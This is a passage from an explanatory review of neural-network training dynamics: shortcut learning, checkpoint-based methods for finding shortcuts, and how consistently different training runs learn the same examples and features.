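The team then varied the shortcut and counted the epochs until the network's answers had a correlation of 0.95 with the true feature (97.5% accuracy) on data where the shortcut was useless. They ran the main comparisons 30 times per setting. Simpler shortcuts generally caused longer delays, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the true feature slowed learning. The delay was small until the shortcut agreed with the label in about 80% of examples, then grew sharply. The formula also gives a slow decline followed by a steep one, though it assumes the network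 has fully learned the shortcut and has not begun to learn the true feature. Given unlimited fresh examples, the network eventually learned the true feature even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time, but it often failed to do so with a limited training set.

Neurons that had learned a strong shortcut kept responding to it even after a separate group of neurons learned the true feature. Retraining only the output layer on balanced data reduced the average weight of the shortcut neurons from 0.97 to 0.01, while that of the true-feature neurons fell from 1.53 to 0.57. A network that relies on a shortcut may therefore already have learned the true feature.

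There is some evidence that networks learn other features even when a shortcut predicts the label perfectly. In a 2020 test by Shah and colleagues, each picture combined a handwritten 0 with a car or a handwritten 1 with a truck. Networks trained on these pictures gave the same answers when the vehicle was replaced, so their outputs depended only on the digit. But *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the strongest features in such networks respond to the vehicle.

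### Using early checkpoints to find shortcuts

If a network learns a shortcut before the true feature, an early checkpoint should misclassify the examples for which the shortcut is wrong. In the example with coloured marks, a checkpoint that used only colour would get exactly the 10 exceptions wrong. Liu and colleagues' 2021 method, Just Train Twice (JTT), uses this idea. It trains a network briefly, then trains a second network with extra weight on the examples the first one got wrong.

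Qiu and colleagues tested JTT and a related method, SPARE, by comparing the examples each selected with the true exceptions. The score was the number of examples that appeared in both sets divided by the number that appeared in at least one. A method that selected 30 images, including 8 of the 10 exceptions, would score 8/32, or 0.25.

Both methods found the exceptions well when the shortcut was much simpler than the true feature, as in the task with products of four and ten numbers. They did worse when the two features were closer in difficulty. In one task, the network had to tell cats from dogs, and each picture also contained a car or a truck that matched the label 95% of the time. In another, both features were built up in steps, so the network learned parts of them at the same time. No early checkpoint gave a score above 0.5 on the harder tasks. After retraining with extra weight on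 the selected examples, the lowest accuracy for any group was 53% for the cats and dogs and 42% for the stepwise features, where chance was 50%.

The starting weights also affect which distinctions a network learns first. When Qiu and colleagues started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, the networks relied little on the shortcut at any point in training, even when it was simple and usually right. An early checkpoint of a pretrained network may therefore make few of the errors that these methods look for.

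These methods also require choosing a checkpoint and the number of examples to select. Qiu and colleagues point out that almost all of them make these choices using a validation set in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Building that set requires knowing what the shortcut is.

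## Does a second training run follow the same path?

The data, the architecture, the optimiser and chance all influence which distinctions a network learns first. Chance enters through the seed, which determines a run's initial weights and the order of its training images. Many of the histories described so far come from a single seed. If a run with another seed follows the same path, the path is evidence about the data and the training method; otherwise, the first history explains only how one network developed.

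### A shared order of easy and hard images

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained many copies of a network on the same data, each with its own initial weights and batches. They calculated two scores for every image at each epoch. The TP-agreement (for "true positive") is the share of copies that classify the image correctly. The agreement is the share that give the most common answer, whether or not it is right. In this invented example, five copies classify three handwritten 7s:

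| Image | Answers of the five copies | TP-agreement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 7 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Slanted 7 | 7, 1, 7, 2, 7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 7 with a faint top stroke | 1, 1, 7, 1, 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The copies are right in 9 of 15 cases, or 60%. Suppose each copy were also right on 60% of the images in a large dataset. If their mistakes were independent, all five would be right on 8% of the images (0.6 to the fifth power) and all five would be wrong on 1%. If they learned the images in exactly the same order, all five would be right on 60% and wrong on the other 40%.

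On ImageNet, 27 copies of ResNet-50 were much closer to the second case. After the first few epochs, most images had a TP-agreement near 0 or near 1, and further training moved images from near 0 to near 1. The same pattern appeared on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a set of faces and a set of programming questions. Even networks trained on different sets of 1,000 clothing pictures learned to classify a common set of test pictures in nearly the same order.

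An image's accessibility score is its average TP-agreement over the epochs, so images that networks learn early have high scores. If the slanted 7 has a TP-agreement of 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 at four epochs, its accessibility is 0.65. Hacohen and colleagues calculated accessibility separately for two groups of 13 ResNet-50s, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99.

This is a correlation between averages, and two single runs agree less closely. If r is the correlation between single runs, the correlation between two averages of k runs each is approximately

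kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With 13 runs in each group, an r of 0.88 between single runs is enough to produce a correlation of 0.99 between the groups. Toneva and colleagues found that forgetting counts had an average correlation of 0.892 between single runs and 0.976 between the totals from two sets of five runs. The formula gives the same 0.976 when applied to their single-run figure.

Different convolutional networks also learned images in much the same order. ResNet-50's accessibility scores correlated at 0.97 with DenseNet's and at 0.87 with those of AlexNet, which made nearly twice as many errors. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then learned others. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) compared the predicted probabilities of many networks during training and found that different architectures took distinguishable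 paths through the same small region of possible predictions. The optimiser and regularisation made little difference to the path.

Some evidence suggests that networks also learn classes in a shared order. Hacohen and colleagues trained 100 copies of a small network on the five small mammals in CIFAR-100. Early in training, the only images that every copy classified correctly came from two of the classes, and the other classes followed later. This may partly reflect which labels the networks overused at first, since a network that labels nearly every image a hamster gets the hamsters right. Fröhlich and colleagues found that some of these early overused labels changed with the order of the training images, so the earliest stage may repeat less reliably than Hacohen and colleagues' result suggests.

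### Where the shared order breaks down

Hacohen and colleagues also built datasets on which networks did not share an order. One contained small striped patches in 12 partly overlapping classes that differed in colour and orientation. For most of training, the TP-agreement of these images clustered around the average accuracy instead of near 0 and 1. In another, the networks had to separate two overlapping clouds of random points, and they seemed to learn the points in independent orders. The networks did well on both tasks, so training by gradient descent doesn't automatically produce a shared order.

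The shared order also disappeared when the researchers shuffled the labels of the small mammals. The networks still memorised every training image, but each in its own order. Random labels leave no general pattern to learn, so this result suggests that the shared order comes from patterns that hold across many images.

The images alone don't determine the order either. AdaBoost, which builds a classifier by adding simple ones in sequence, learned CIFAR-10 images in an order that correlated at only 0.35 with the neural networks' order. When AdaBoost used features from a pretrained network instead of pixels, it became much more accurate, but the correlation fell to 0.05.

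### Which images do fine-tuned networks forget?

Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, asked whether fine-tuned networks forget the same training images from run to run. They used two networks pretrained on ImageNet, the convolutional ResNet-18 and the transformer DeiT-Small, and fine-tuned them on OCTDL (2,064 retinal scans in seven classes) and CUB-200 (11,788 photographs of 200 bird species). They trained only the output layer for five epochs, then the whole network for up to 45 more, and checked every training image after each epoch. In the main comparison, ten runs with different seeds used the same training images, so only the new output layer's initial weights, the augmentation and the order of the batches varied.

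The resulting traces had four shapes. In the invented traces below, 1 means correct and 0 means wrong.

| Shape | Example | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0–1.6% |
| Learned and never forgotten | 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 55–77% |
| Learned, then lost for good | 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 0.1–0.8% |
| Forgotten and relearned | 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 | the rest, about 21–45% |

Daga and Ramu first tried to summarise each trace with an exponential curve, which psychologists have used to describe human forgetting. The curve gives the probability of a correct answer as e^(−λt), where t is the number of epochs since the network first learned the image and a larger λ means faster forgetting. This curve can only fall, so it can't fit the trace of an image that the network forgets and then relearns.

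In the last example, the trace from the first correct answer onward is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The best-fitting exponential has a λ of about 0.04 and a total squared error of 0.92. A flat line at the trace's average, 0.83, fits better, with a total squared error of 0.83. R², the usual measure of fit, is 1 minus the ratio of the first total to the second, or about −0.1. For real traces with at least one forgetting event, the average R² was also slightly negative in all four combinations of network and dataset.

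The fit had looked much better, with an R² of 0.52 to 0.77, when images that were never forgotten counted as perfect fits. Trying two other falling curves barely improved the fit. A simpler description is that, from one epoch to the next, a network had a 2–5% chance of forgetting an image and a 47–70% chance of relearning a forgotten one.

In practice, λ mainly separates images that a network forgets at some point from those it never forgets. Its values still agreed moderately well between seeds. The table gives average rank correlations between pairs of runs.

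| Network and data | λ | Forgetting count | Epoch first learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, retinal scans | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| DeiT-Small, retinal scans | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-18, birds | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| DeiT-Small, birds | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.56 |

An earlier version of the paper reported almost no agreement between runs, with correlations between 0.002 and 0.137. The correlations were this low because images were matched by their position in the training set, even though each seed produced a different set. Matching images from the same runs by file name raised the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.53.

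Toneva and colleagues compared such scores across repeated runs of networks trained from scratch, and found much closer agreement than Daga and Ramu did. Daga and Ramu write, incorrectly, that earlier work, including this study, had not reported what happens to the scores in a repeated run. The two studies used different kinds of correlation, but their results may differ mainly because pretrained networks forget so little. If most images have a count of zero and many others a count of one, a single chance event can greatly change an image's rank.

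Averaging explains much of the remaining difference from Hacohen and colleagues' results. By the formula above, correlations of 0.37 to 0.59 between single runs would become 0.88 to 0.95 between averages of 13 runs.

Run-to-run noise doesn't explain the difference between architectures. The λ values of ResNet-18 and DeiT-Small had a correlation of only 0.30 on the retinal scans and 0.19 on the birds. Dividing these correlations by the geometric mean of the two networks' own run-to-run correlations estimates what they would be if λ were averaged over unlimited runs, about 0.59 and 0.48. Hacohen and colleagues found correlations of 0.87 or more on ImageNet, but they compared convolutional networks with each other. DeiT-Small also trained for about half as many epochs as ResNet-18, though the gap remained when Daga and Ramu cut all the runs to the same length.

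### What one run can tell you about one image

A rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.59 is too weak to support firm claims about individual images. If the scores in both runs followed a bell curve, two randomly chosen images would keep their order in the second run 63% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These figures are rough because many of the real scores are tied at zero.

Runs agree more on the most fragile images. Even between the two architectures, the tenth of images with the highest λ overlapped by about 45% on the retinal scans and 25% on the birds, compared with 10% by chance. An image that one network repeatedly forgets is therefore worth inspecting more closely, but another run may well learn it without trouble. Getting rankings that correlate at 0.9 would require averaging about 7 to 16 runs, depending on the network and dataset.

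When networks train from scratch, an image's difficulty rank remains uncertain even after averaging over a few runs. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained 40 ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared several measures of difficulty, including forgetting counts. When they averaged each measure over five runs and then over five others, the median change in an image's rank was 3% to 10% of the dataset, or 1,500 to 5,000 places. Between the two sets of runs, 5% to 20% of the images switched between the easy half and the hard half of the dataset. Scores generally varied more for hard images, which are the ones people most want to explain.

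### The same order from different features

Two networks can learn images in a similar order without using the same features. A clear 7 has a top stroke, a corner and a long slanted stroke, so a network that relies on any one of them can classify it correctly. A 7 with only one of these features will tend to be learned later. This would fit I2X's second run, in which the network began to separate 7 from 2 using a different prototype than in the first run.

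But Hacohen and colleagues' results limit how different the features can be. If each network started with one of the three features at random, a 7 that has only the corner would have a TP-agreement of about one third early in training. On natural images, few examples stayed at such middle values. So the networks either mostly use the same features or use different ones that nearly always occur in the same images.

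Measurements of the networks' internal activity do show differences between runs. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a ResNet-20 at the start of training, slightly changed one, and trained both on identical batches of CIFAR-10. Changing a single weight was enough to make the copies reach different solutions. Mixing the two finished sets of weights in various proportions produced networks with a much higher loss than either original, and renumbering one network's units to line up with the other's did not remove this increase. Activity in the late layers of the two trained networks also differed.

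The same small change had much less effect when the researchers made it 0.5% of the way through training. If runs are forked during the first few updates, even an irrelevant change could make the copies diverge, so those experiments need extra controls.

Differences can persist even after long training on the same data. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small networks from identical initial weights. One network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits with the same batches. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks exceeded 97% accuracy and came within 0.2 percentage points of each other. At that point, the networks' average CKA across two layers was 0.86, and they disagreed on about 3% of images.

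In a further experiment with five pairs of networks, the activity of the two networks in a pair had not become more alike after 50,000 shared updates. Yet linear probes trained on 500 images per digit were almost equally accurate on both networks, so the class information was about equally available in each. Reversing the order of whole groups of digits is a much larger change than reshuffling the images, and a CKA below 1 doesn't show which features differ.

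### Matching features across runs

A direct test would train many image classifiers with different random seeds and save each one after the same numbers of updates. Researchers would match features between runs at each checkpoint by comparing their activity on a shared probe set, then compare when each feature appeared. They would also switch off each matched feature to see whether it helped separate the same classes in every run. Varying the initial weights and the image order separately would show which contributes more to the differences between runs.

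*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this question for language models. The study compared five copies of GPT-2 Small at 25%, 50% and 75% of training. It counted a neuron as universal if the correlation between its activity and that of its best match in another copy was more than 0.5 higher than the correlation with its best match in a randomly rotated version of that copy. About 4.7% of neurons were universal at the first checkpoint and 5.7% at the last, and more than 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

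Switching off the universal neurons changed the models' predictions far more than switching off all the others, even though the others made up about 94% of the total. The comparison would be worth repeating with groups of equal size. The first checkpoint came too late to show whether the universal neurons had formed in the same order in each model.

The copies may have shared more than 5% of their features, because one copy may spread a feature over several neurons while another concentrates it in one. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) describes early work on convolutional networks in which groups of units covered the same patterns in different networks, although the individual units did not match.

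Sparse autoencoders could find such features, but some mismatches between runs would come from the autoencoders' own seeds, especially with large autoencoders. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), retraining an autoencoder with another seed reproduced 92% of its features when it had 512 units and only 55% when it had 32,768. The comparison would also need a baseline from untrained networks. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found that untrained networks shared dimensions far more often than expected by chance.

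*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) comes closer to comparing whole training histories. It tracked how the parts of a small language model responded to different kinds of token during four training runs, each with a different seed. The large-scale structure was very similar in all four. The runs differed most after the curves for different kinds of token had begun to separate. If classifiers behave the same way, their training runs should share the broad early divisions and differ more in how they later separate similar classes, such as 7 and 1.
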